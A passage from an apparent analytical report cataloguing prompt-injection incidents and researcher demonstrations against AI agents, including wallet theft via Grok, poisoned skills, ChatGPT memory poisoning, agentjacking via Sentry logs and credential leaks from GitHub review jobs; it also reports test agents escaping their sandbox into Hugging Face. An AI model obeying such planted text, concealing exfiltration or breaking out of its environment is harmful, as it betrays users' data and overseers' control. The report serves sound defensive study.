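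An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. They restored it after the theft and advised people who run such wallets to turn off orders that arrive through replies on X. According to The Insider, 80 percent of the funds were returned, and Bankr planned to discuss with DRB's holders whether the attacker could keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

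On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended all transactions and promised to repay every loss. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimates losses of at least $170,000. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000 and that the total loss was unconfirmed.

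Both outlets cite Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who blamed the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But his post attributes that explanation to a reply by Bankrbot. A language model's account of its own failure is weak evidence, and Bankrbot could have been repeating what people had written about the earlier theft. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of another login to his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware, which also fits stolen keys better than a tricked agent. The theft is certain, but prompt injection is only one possible cause.

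In November 2024, before the Grok wallet case, a player won about $47,000 by persuading an agent called Freysa to release a prize fund that its makers had told it never to release. Unlike the Grok case, this was a game whose organisers had invited the public to try. Agents can also lose money without an attacker. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes* (2026) describes a trading bot that mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

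### Office and customer-service assistants

In the account takeovers reported in June, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram and Facebook accounts. Hackaday, citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media, names accounts belonging to Barack Obama, the US Space Force and the retailer Sephora among the targets. The attackers asked the assistant to change an account's email address. When prompted for a verification code, they talked the assistant into changing the password without one. They also used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear near the account's owner and avoid Meta's location checks.

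This counts as a completed attack because screenshots show the conversations and the attackers obtained working accounts. The attackers prompted the assistant directly, without planting a document, and there was hardly any chain. Meta had given the assistant the power to change accounts and let it decide when to skip the verification code. A conventional program that required the code for every password change would have stopped the attack, however persuasive the attackers were.

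Indirect injection against office software is easiest to find in job applications. In July 2026, Stanford researcher Ya'el Courtney was screening applicants for a laboratory job when she found several CVs with instructions in tiny white text for any AI system reading them to advance the candidate. Some also included an instruction not to reveal the hidden text. Search Engine Journal also reports a study by Mohan Zhang and colleagues of 196,682 real CVs, collected over several years by the recruitment company hireEZ. Roughly 1 percent, or about 2,000, contained hidden instructions.

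Ordinary people made these attempts on a large scale in real job applications. The figure counts what applicants wrote, not how many screening tools followed the injected instructions or whether any candidate got an interview as a result. The likely harm is also at the model layer, as a misleading recommendation, unless an employer lets the software reject or invite people by itself.

Theft of company files would be more serious, but the prominent examples are demonstrations. They include EchoLeak in 2025 and an attack Willison (2026) describes, which made Microsoft's Copilot Cowork assistant send out files. A real theft of this kind could easily escape notice.

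### Agents that load third-party skills

A skill is a folder of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*. The main file, SKILL.md, is plain text, and the folder can also contain programs for the agent to run. Users download skills from public marketplaces, much as programmers download packages from npm. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need a trick to get its text into the model's context, because users install the skill on purpose.

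On 1 February 2026, the security researcher Levi found nine malicious skills on ClawHub, which he calls the largest open marketplace for skills. One attacker had published all nine, and they had about 6,880 downloads. Levi believed this was the first documented supply-chain attack designed to compromise agents through the text they read, although the Amazon Q prompt of 2025 was arguably an earlier example. Trent describes a larger campaign, ClawHavoc, in which skills directed agents to download and run a program that steals browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

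Some malicious skills contain nothing that a conventional virus scanner would recognise. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found one that told the agent to send API keys (passwords that programs use to access a service), tokens and configuration files to an outside address. It described this as "maintenance" and advised the agent not to mention it to the user. They reported in May that the file had been active for nearly two months without a single detection, but they did not name any victims.

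Attackers can also wait until a skill is popular before making it harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity found this on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left them harmless while downloads accumulated. They then added instructions to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys and send them out with details of the computer. Users who reviewed a skill only once, before installing it, would have missed this. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still have to delete copies they already installed.

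One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. That figure counts installations, not users, and some presumably date from when the skills were still harmless. Zenity could not say how many users lost anything, despite TechRadar's headline about more victims than ever. With this many installations, it would be surprising if no agent had obeyed, so the skills campaigns probably include completed attacks. But public reports do not document one from beginning to end. The closest is The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack*, which links a reported hack to a poisoned SKILL.md file, but its account lacks independent confirmation.

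In another campaign, FakeGit, the security company Island had found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, created by some 6,600 accounts, by July 2026. The repositories delivered SmartLoader, a program that installs software for stealing passwords and active login sessions. More than 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Files in about 200 of the repositories had more than 14 million downloads. These download figures are even less informative about agents, because most of the repositories did not pretend to be AI tools and their instructions worked on people as well as on agents.

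Island tested whether agents would find these repositories without being given a link. When asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both put the same malicious repository first, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious repository's installation steps, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code inspected the repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

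The Hacker News' *FakeGit Campaign Uses 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread SmartLoader Malware* (2026) says an agent could carry out the attacker's instructions without any human involvement. The malware campaign is real, but the agent's part in it has so far been shown only in tests, where the agent gave the instructions to a user, who would still have had to follow them.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely because researchers count different things. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16 percent, with one attacker responsible for more than half. He also cites a Snyk study that found a critical problem in roughly 13.4 percent of the skills it examined. Snyk's category covers much more than deliberate attacks, including passwords that authors carelessly left in files.

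A later study by Ox Security covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26 percent of the skills Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description). None ran code on installation. About 44 percent contained instructions to send data out, so Ox evidently did not count all such instructions as prompt injection. These percentages cover only skills that already looked suspicious, so they don't measure how common malicious skills are overall. The findings suggest that a scanner that checks only what a skill runs on installation would miss most of the danger.

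## Agent incidents that injected text did not drive

Lists of attacks on AI agents often mix prompt injection with incidents that worked some other way. Trent, for example, groups malicious skills with hijacked sessions, rogue agents and a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. In all of them, he argues, the agent has its user's privileges, loads content from strangers and acts with little human review. That grouping makes sense for a company deciding how far to trust its agents, but it is a poor basis for counting prompt injections.

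A simple test for inclusion is whether the attack would have failed if no model had obeyed the planted text. The Cline theft would have failed, on the most likely account, because the attacker needed Claude to follow the issue title. The theft from Grok's wallet would have failed too. An incident does not pass the test just because a model was present or its description includes the word "injection", which also names several older attacks on ordinary programs.

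### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Between 21 and 28 February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of well-known open-source projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that Varun Sharma, co-founder of StepSecurity, disclosed the campaign. AI was on the attacking side in this incident. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude Opus model, but its owner could have written that whatever was behind the account, so the description is weak evidence of how much the agent did alone.

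Most of the attacks used weaknesses in GitHub Actions unrelated to language models. HEAL Security, a security news site, says the main one is a setting that starts a job when an outsider proposes a change to a project. The job runs with the project's privileges, and some projects also let it run the outsider's code. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* lists this method for awesome-go, where the attacker ran code and stole a token. The attacker also hid a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code) at a Microsoft project, and another in a file name at Datadog.

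Those two attacks resemble the one on Cline, where the hostile text was in an issue title. But at Microsoft and Datadog, an ordinary command shell read the name and ran the command inside it, so the attacks didn't need a model to follow instructions. The developers could have prevented them by passing the name to the shell as plain data, much as a parameterised query passes input to a database.

One target, a project called ambient-code, did face prompt injection. According to StepSecurity's findings, as relayed by HEAL Security, hackerbot-claw replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions for Claude Code to commit unauthorised changes and post fake approval comments. Claude Code refused and called the file a "textbook AI agent supply-chain attack". Upwind lists code execution there only as "potential" and records no stolen token. This incident counts as a found attempt because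 the model did not obey and the attack failed.

According to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Datadog's own account, an AI-based detector caught the first attack on the company's projects, and the defences of a Claude-based GitHub tool stopped the second, which used prompt injection.

Claude refused these requests but followed the injected title every time in Khan's test. The difference may be that installing a package is routine, while posting fake approvals is suspicious whoever asks for it. The refusals are therefore not strong evidence that Claude would have refused a more routine request.

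### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the most serious damage. The news aggregator daily.dev reports that the attacker deleted 178 releases and published a suspicious extension for the VS Code editor. The project also lost more than 32,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

Injected text did not drive the break-in, since the attacker got in through the build pipeline. The extension is harder to classify. Pillar Security reported that the extension directed coding agents already on developers' computers to collect secrets. It calls this "promptware in its purest form", because a short prompt did what would normally require a malicious program. If those agents had ignored the prompt, the theft of secrets would have failed, but the attacker would still have controlled Trivy's releases. The 2025 Nx attack had a similar division between the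 break-in and the theft of secrets.

Some reports also link the Trivy compromise to one at LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many different language models. Such a link would not make LiteLLM a prompt-injection case, though its connection with language models makes it easy to mistake for one. Supply-chain attacks commonly spread when one project runs another's altered software or when an attacker reuses stolen credentials, and neither route requires a model to follow injected instructions.

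### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, someone placed an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor's *Security notice* states that the altered version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports "about 5,000" infected users instead of giving the number as an upper limit.

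OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the trojanized Claude Code extension differed from the normal version in only one script file, which had 66 malicious lines inserted before the real code. The extension looked genuine because the rest was unchanged. The malicious lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains that users did not have to open Claude Code or type anything.

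The code tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, a standard system for remote login. It added the attacker's key to the list of accepted keys and opened a connection to the attacker's server, retrying about once a minute. It also sent out details of the computer, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could have used those names to decide which machines to search first.

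The remote login failed on most machines. Turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and the attacker's code also contained errors. Phorion, the Mac security company that found the extension, warned that the attacker could still have accessed a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Cursor later had the attacker's server taken offline. It advised affected users to replace any credentials accessible from the machine, because the attacker could have stolen some while the connection worked.

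The incident did not require a model to follow any text, so it was not a prompt injection. The code would have run the same way in an extension with no model, such as a colour picker.

That verdict covers only what happened after publication, because Cursor has not explained how the attacker got into its marketplace. Researchers disagree about where the altered version appeared. Phorion reported finding it on OpenVSX, and OpenSourceMalware says its copy came from there, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that OpenVSX was compromised. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic said neither its systems nor its employees' laptops were compromised. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace, which is consistent with an intrusion at Cursor but does not prove there was one.

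Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that the attacker altered two versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and that Microsoft found no malicious copies in its marketplace or on npm. If investigators later found that an injected instruction had led an agent to hand over the publishing credentials, the case would resemble Cline and count as an incident driven by injected text.

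### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI checked plugins. The security company AIR found it in May 2026 and published it on 17 September.

A plugin marketplace can review a plugin and "pin" it to the reviewed version using a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked which code they had received. Git, the program that manages the code, allows a branch to have the same name as a commit hash, and it can then select the branch instead of the snapshot. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put malicious code in such a branch and have the agent install it as the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different error with the same result.

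The attack could also reach plugins already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the agent would fetch the code again without the user doing anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that the attack is limited because GitHub rejects branch names of this kind. Other hosts, including Bitbucket, allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub pointed to this protection, but the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

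Plugin4Shell is a demonstration in which AIR built working attacks against all four agents. The fix is a single check that the installed code matches the pin. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their products. As of September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

The flaw fails the test because the error is in the program around the model. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* likewise describes it as an attack on the plugin distribution system, not on the model or the agent. An attacker could use the flaw to deliver a file of instructions instead of a program, which would be prompt injection. But a plugin can run code with its user's permissions, so an attacker would have little reason to rely on a model following instructions.

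### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. Manifold Security found that another extension could make it start a task by faking a user's click on Anthropic's website. Browsers mark whether a click came from a real person, but the Claude extension did not check the mark, according to TechRadar. Manifold reported this to Anthropic on 21 May. The flaw was still present in the version released on 7 July. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed it independently and reported that it was unpatched as of 14 July.

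The attacker could choose only from nine tasks that Anthropic had written. By default, the user also had to approve the task before Claude acted. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" were not asked, which raised the severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10. Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the fake clicks as part of a wider security effort, IT-Branschen reports.

This comes closer to prompt injection than Plugin4Shell does, since the attack achieves nothing unless Claude carries out the task. But the flaw fails the test because Anthropic wrote the text that Claude follows, and the attacker only decides when Claude receives it. An earlier form of the attack would have passed, because until May other extensions could send Claude any prompt. Anthropic introduced the fixed list to stop that. A forged click could still lead to an injection if the attacker had also written a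 page that the task made Claude read.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Sucuri (2026), a website security company, writes that the agents' test environment had no direct internet connection but relied on a package service that did. The agents got around the restriction by exploiting a vulnerability in that service. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Most failed, but an agent could quickly try another approach or build on another agent's discovery.

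Nobody has reported that an outsider's instruction caused the break-in. The agents did the damage while working on a test that OpenAI had set them. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that no planted text existed, because a downloaded package could have contained some. Based on what is publicly known, the incident belongs with failures to control an agent's own behaviour. Tighter isolation might have prevented it, but better separation of instructions from data would not have.

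### Where the line is hard to draw

These distinctions can considerably change a count of successful attacks. According to the daily.dev summary, hackerbot-claw ran code at five of its seven targets. Counting the whole campaign as prompt injection could add five successes to the total, even though both reported injection attempts failed.

Some cases do not fit a single label because their stages work differently. A count of systems that attackers entered through prompt injection should exclude Trivy, but a count of attacks that used injected text at any stage could reasonably include it. A catalogue that does not specify which count it uses will be hard to compare with others.

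The test can also produce different results for victims of the same campaign. A developer who personally followed the instructions in a FakeGit repository fell for an ordinary trick, but if an agent had read and followed them without asking, the attack would have succeeded because the agent obeyed the text.

Missing evidence is the biggest obstacle to classifying incidents. Without the archived issue title, the Cline compromise would have looked like an ordinary token theft. Cases with no such record, like the hijacked coding-assistant session that Mandiant investigated, are better classified as undetermined, since a wrong guess either way would distort the count.

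## Researchers' demonstrations against products in use

Demonstrations rarely have missing records, because the researchers write the planted text themselves and watch what the agent does with it. But they show only that an attack route existed, not that anyone else used it.

Incident catalogues sometimes list demonstrations as completed attacks. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary stating that data thefts "had already occurred". Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the original account by the security company that found the flaw, describes only the company's own tests. A demonstration can still lead to a real attack. Someone used Khan's public test against Cline less than four weeks after it became visible.

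### Orders stored in ChatGPT's memory

ZombieAgent is a group of attacks on ChatGPT, which can connect to a user's Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and similar accounts. In the simplest attack, Radware sent the user an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. An attacker could hide such text, for example by making it white on a white background. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the inbox, followed the instructions and sent out private data before the user saw anything. The data left through OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer could not detect the theft.

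After Radware published a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in September 2025, OpenAI tried to prevent this kind of theft by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened. Radware got around this by supplying a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and having ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the data. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, finding this bypass took only modest effort.

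The email led to a single theft. To gain lasting access, Radware put instructions in a file. When the user shared the file with ChatGPT, those instructions added two rules to its long-term memory. The first required ChatGPT, whenever the user sent a message, to look for an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and follow its instructions. The second required it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in new conversations.

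OpenAI had anticipated part of this too. ChatGPT could not use its memory after using a connected account in the same conversation, and it would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But it could read its memory before the mailbox, and the stored rule pointed to an email instead of a web address. An attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email with the same subject line, which would give them command and control as well as persistence, in the terms used by Brodt and colleagues.

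Radware also showed how the attack could spread. Its email directed ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to Radware's server, where ordinary software emailed the same instructions to each address. Each new recipient was at risk only if they had also connected ChatGPT to their email and asked it to do something there. Radware gives no figure for how far such an attack would spread, and the test doesn't show how fast it would.

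Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles security reports for OpenAI. Three days later it submitted an improved version of the attack that it said worked 100 percent of the time, without giving the number of trials. Bugcrowd independently reproduced the attack the next day, which is stronger evidence than the percentage. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes the fix as a limit on opening links that come from emails. Like the earlier fix, it blocks one way of sending data out but does not stop ChatGPT from reading hidden instructions.

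Later in 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a similar idea with much less evidence. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, imagines a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant stores this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. Faizan wrote a short program that searches the page for set phrases and saves what it finds. The program contains no language model, so it cannot show whether a real assistant would store or believe the text. Faizan says that it is "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", but Forcepoint advertises the same research under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory".

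The idea is plausible, since researchers had already demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. ZombieAgent is direct evidence that it works on ChatGPT. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which is close to Faizan's false booking company. Faizan proposes recording where each memory came from and holding back suspicious ones until the user confirms them. That might have caught ZombieAgent's rules, since he lists text that tries to set the agent's behaviour for all future requests as a warning sign.

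### Continuing orders from a remote server

The ZombieAgent email did nothing until the user gave ChatGPT a task involving the mailbox. *Reprompt*, by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack that began as soon as the victim clicked a link. Varonis found it in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant.

A link to Copilot, like links to other AI products, can contain a question that Copilot answers when the page opens, as if the user had typed it. Varonis put its instructions in such a link, so the victim saw a genuine Microsoft address. After the click, Copilot followed the instructions within the victim's logged-in session and contacted Varonis's server, adding the victim's username to the address it requested. Copilot's safeguards removed private data from the first such request but not from a repeated one. In the researchers' test, an invented secret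 phrase was missing from the first request but present in the second.

The server then directed the rest of the attack. Each of its replies contained an instruction for Copilot to send another piece of information to a specified address. Copilot sent the user's local time, their location, what it had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange could continue after the victim closed the chat. An attacker could base each question on the previous answer, for instance by asking about work after learning the victim's profession. Someone who later examined the link would find only the opening instructions and could not tell from them what else the attacker had taken.

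Varonis claims an attacker could take any amount or type of data, but the attack could reach only what Copilot could read in that session. For a consumer account, that is mostly personal information and past conversations.

Copilot received the attacker's text as the user's own message, so better separation of instructions from data would not have stopped the first step. Microsoft could have prevented that step by making Copilot wait for the user to submit the message. Varonis recommends that vendors treat text from links as untrusted and apply their safeguards to every request, not only the first.

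Varonis gives no success rate. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), and it never affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. By June, Varonis had found a similar attack, SearchLeak, on the business version's search function. That assistant can read whatever the employee can read in the company's Microsoft 365, so the same method put much more valuable data at risk. Varonis has also reported single-click attacks on Copilot (CoSnitch) and on the software company Atlassian's assistant (RovoBlast).

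### A false error report that ran code

The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot took information, but in June 2026 researchers at the start-up Tenet Security showed how similar planted text could be used to run a program on a developer's computer. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the technique "agentjacking".

The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software in use. Each Sentry project has an identifier that websites include in their public code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone who copies the identifier can submit a report. Tenet submitted a false report containing a section that looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the error and recommended running a diagnostic package.

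The report had no effect until a developer asked a coding agent to fix the project's Sentry errors. The agent then fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, followed the advice, and downloaded and ran the package from npm with the developer's permissions. Tenet controlled the package and used it only to confirm that the attack worked. A malicious package could have taken cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from the same machine.

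*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the package even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says the rate comes from controlled tests, but neither article gives the number of trials.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations also ran Tenet's test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet describes its testing as controlled, but Hackread does not mention whether the organisations had agreed to take part. If they had not, the test was close to a completed attack, since an outsider's text directed agents on real systems, though without stealing anything. Either way, the test is better evidence than a laboratory test would be that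 agents obey planted text in the configurations companies use every day.

Tenet's most widely repeated figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, is weaker evidence. It counts organisations whose Sentry identifiers Tenet found and could use to submit reports. Many may have no coding agent connected to Sentry, in which case a false report would only appear alongside the real ones. Dividing the 100 organisations by the 2,388 would give a success rate only if Tenet sent a false report to all 2,388.

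Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and published it six days later. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the weakness but refused to make a fundamental change because it considered the problem "technically not defensible". Instead, it began filtering out one specific piece of text from Tenet's test. An attacker could get past this filter by using different words.

Sentry has a reasonable point, because its service depends on accepting reports from browsers it cannot verify. But Sentry could still make its own advice harder to imitate in a submitted report. That would remove the disguise Tenet used, though it would not guarantee safety, since Ye and colleagues found that a model may treat text as trusted because of how it sounds.

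### From one agent to another

Tenet presented more attacks at the security conference DEF CON in August, under the name GhostJacking. In one, planted text passed from one agent to another. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors. When the coding agent Cursor asked Sentry about an error, Seer read the false report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor then ran the malicious package, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

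This is lateral movement in the kill chain, and it works much like the theft from Grok's wallet. In both cases, the attacker could not directly instruct the agent with the useful permissions, but could influence another agent which that agent trusted. Seer also made the planted text more convincing, because Cursor received it as Sentry's analysis rather than a stranger's error report. A defence that only checked whether the message came from Seer would have let it through. Published accounts of the talk give no success rate for this attack.

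Tenet demonstrated an attack through Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and directs their traffic. Tenet sent a website a request with instructions hidden in the part that normally identifies the visitor's browser. Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocked the request and recorded it word for word, including the instructions. When someone asked an agent to review the blocked requests, it mistook the instructions for a security finding. To fix the supposed problem, it changed the domain's settings so that visitors and email could go to the attacker, then reported the issue as resolved. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The rate may not apply to other models.

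A third attack used keys for the monitoring service Datadog. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public website code. The researchers used such a key to add a false error to a log. Claude Code read the error and ran a package that took cloud credentials.

Tenet said it had reported everything and that the vendors had fixed what they could before the talk. It added that the platforms acknowledged they could not fix the underlying weakness themselves. Tenet sells the kind of monitoring it recommends instead, but its account of the platforms' position matches Sentry's reply in June. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw Tenet had found, in which a planted document could make Claude Desktop send data past its network restrictions.

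### A repository with no visible malware

Tenet's agents obeyed advice in a tool's output. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows that an agent can also run an attacker's code while following a project's ordinary setup steps. Hall and Engelbrecht published the attack on 25 June for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems.

Researchers built a GitHub repository for an invented software product and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to start the program. This produced an error message containing a command to initialise the program first, which Claude Code ran. The command started a setup script that fetched another command from the public directory computers use to look up internet addresses, then ran it. This opened a connection from the developer's computer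 that let the researchers type their own commands.

The connection gave them the developer's permissions on the machine, including access to any keys stored in its settings. The terminal showed only two routine setup messages. An attacker could also change the final command at any time by editing the directory entry, without touching the repository, so a scan of the repository's files would not reveal which command would run later.

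Hall and Engelbrecht write that every file in the repository is ordinary and passes review. The final, malicious command is indeed not in the repository, but the setup script runs whatever an outside source returns, and an experienced reviewer could recognise that as dangerous without seeing the command.

Whether this is prompt injection is debatable. The setup notes contained no unusual request, and a developer who followed them by hand would have got the same result. The attack depends on either the agent or the developer following the notes, so it resembles the FakeGit repositories, where the same text could mislead either. Using an agent mainly removes the chance that a person will read the script before running it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts download.

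The researchers describe a successful attack but do not report how often it succeeded, which permission settings Claude Code was using, or how Anthropic responded. Their account is good evidence that the route existed, but it does not show how reliably an attacker could use it.

### Review jobs that published their own keys

Comment and Control, an attack published in April 2026, targeted agents running in GitHub's build pipelines instead of on a developer's computer. Aonan Guan developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes attacks on three widely used agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

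Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes, known as pull requests, for security flaws. The researchers put an instruction in the title of a pull request. The agent ran commands that found credentials on the temporary computer it was using, then published the credentials as a security finding, SecurityWeek reports. The researchers used the title and comments of an issue to obtain a full API key from Google's Gemini CLI Action. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent also exposed credentials.

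The first step resembles the Cline attack, in which an issue title reached Claude's prompt, but the data got out differently. The agents posted the stolen keys on GitHub, where Guan and his colleagues could read them without setting up a server to receive them. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that the jobs start automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue, with no action by anyone at the project. A firewall that blocked connections to unfamiliar servers would not have prevented the theft, because a review agent needs to post on GitHub. Keeping the keys where the agent cannot read them would be a better defence.

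The damage depends on what the stolen credential allows. An attacker with a key for a language model can use the model at the project's expense. A stolen GitHub token can be much more serious. GMO Flatt Security examined Anthropic's standard job for running Claude Code on GitHub and found that it uses a token with powerful permissions unless the developer supplies a different one. GMO Flatt Security warns that this is risky when the job also reads text from strangers.

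All three vendors paid the researchers rewards, Claw Times reports, citing The Register. None published a security advisory or a CVE, which is an entry in the public list of known software flaws. The payments suggest the vendors accepted the findings, but they do not show whether a fix followed. Many companies rely on CVEs to learn which of their programs need updating, so people maintaining a project that still uses an old version of one of these jobs might never learn of the problem.

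### Did the attacks need unusual settings?

Vendors can answer some demonstrations by saying that the attack requires unusual settings or a user's approval. This was a fair reply to part of the forged-click attack on Claude for Chrome, where approval was on by default. It is a weak reply to Reprompt, which used a standard feature of Copilot and needed only a click. ZombieAgent is a mixed case because ChatGPT's memory is on by default, but users have to connect their email accounts themselves. Still, it is hard to call that setting unusual, since connecting an account takes a few clicks and is the feature's intended use.

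The reply is stronger for the Cloudflare attack, because the agent needed permission both to read the firewall's records and to change the domain's settings. Someone whose agent only reviews logs could withhold the second permission. Tenet found 48 organisations with a setup that might be vulnerable, including six of the Fortune 500. That is few compared with Cloudflare's total number of customers, but hijacking even one large company's domain could do a lot of harm.

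Agentjacking works only if a developer has connected a coding agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands. Tenet's free protective tool requires a person to approve every command, which would give the developer a chance to notice an unfamiliar package. However, the false report presents the package as Sentry's recommended fix, so a developer in a hurry might approve it. Agents ran the test package at 100 or more organisations, which suggests that the necessary settings are fairly common, or at least not limited to careless hobbyists.

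Approval would have helped even less against the 0DIN repository. The developer would have seen only a request to run the setup command recommended in the project's notes, not the command the script would later download. Approval would have been a real safeguard only if the agent had inspected the script and shown the developer what it did. An isolated environment without the developer's keys would protect better, because it limits the damage even when the developer approves the request.

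Whether a stranger could carry out Comment and Control depends on where the text comes from. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from certain jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. A stranger's pull-request attack would therefore often work only if the project had chosen a riskier setting. Some projects do, and hackerbot-claw had exploited that setting in February. The protection also does not cover issues, which were the way into Cline's triage job.

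## Counts of malicious instructions on the web

Researchers can find malicious instructions on public web pages more easily than those hidden in private emails. Several teams have searched the web for these instructions to learn what people are trying to make AI systems do. Their results differ widely, mainly because they searched different pages and counted different things.

### Google's scan

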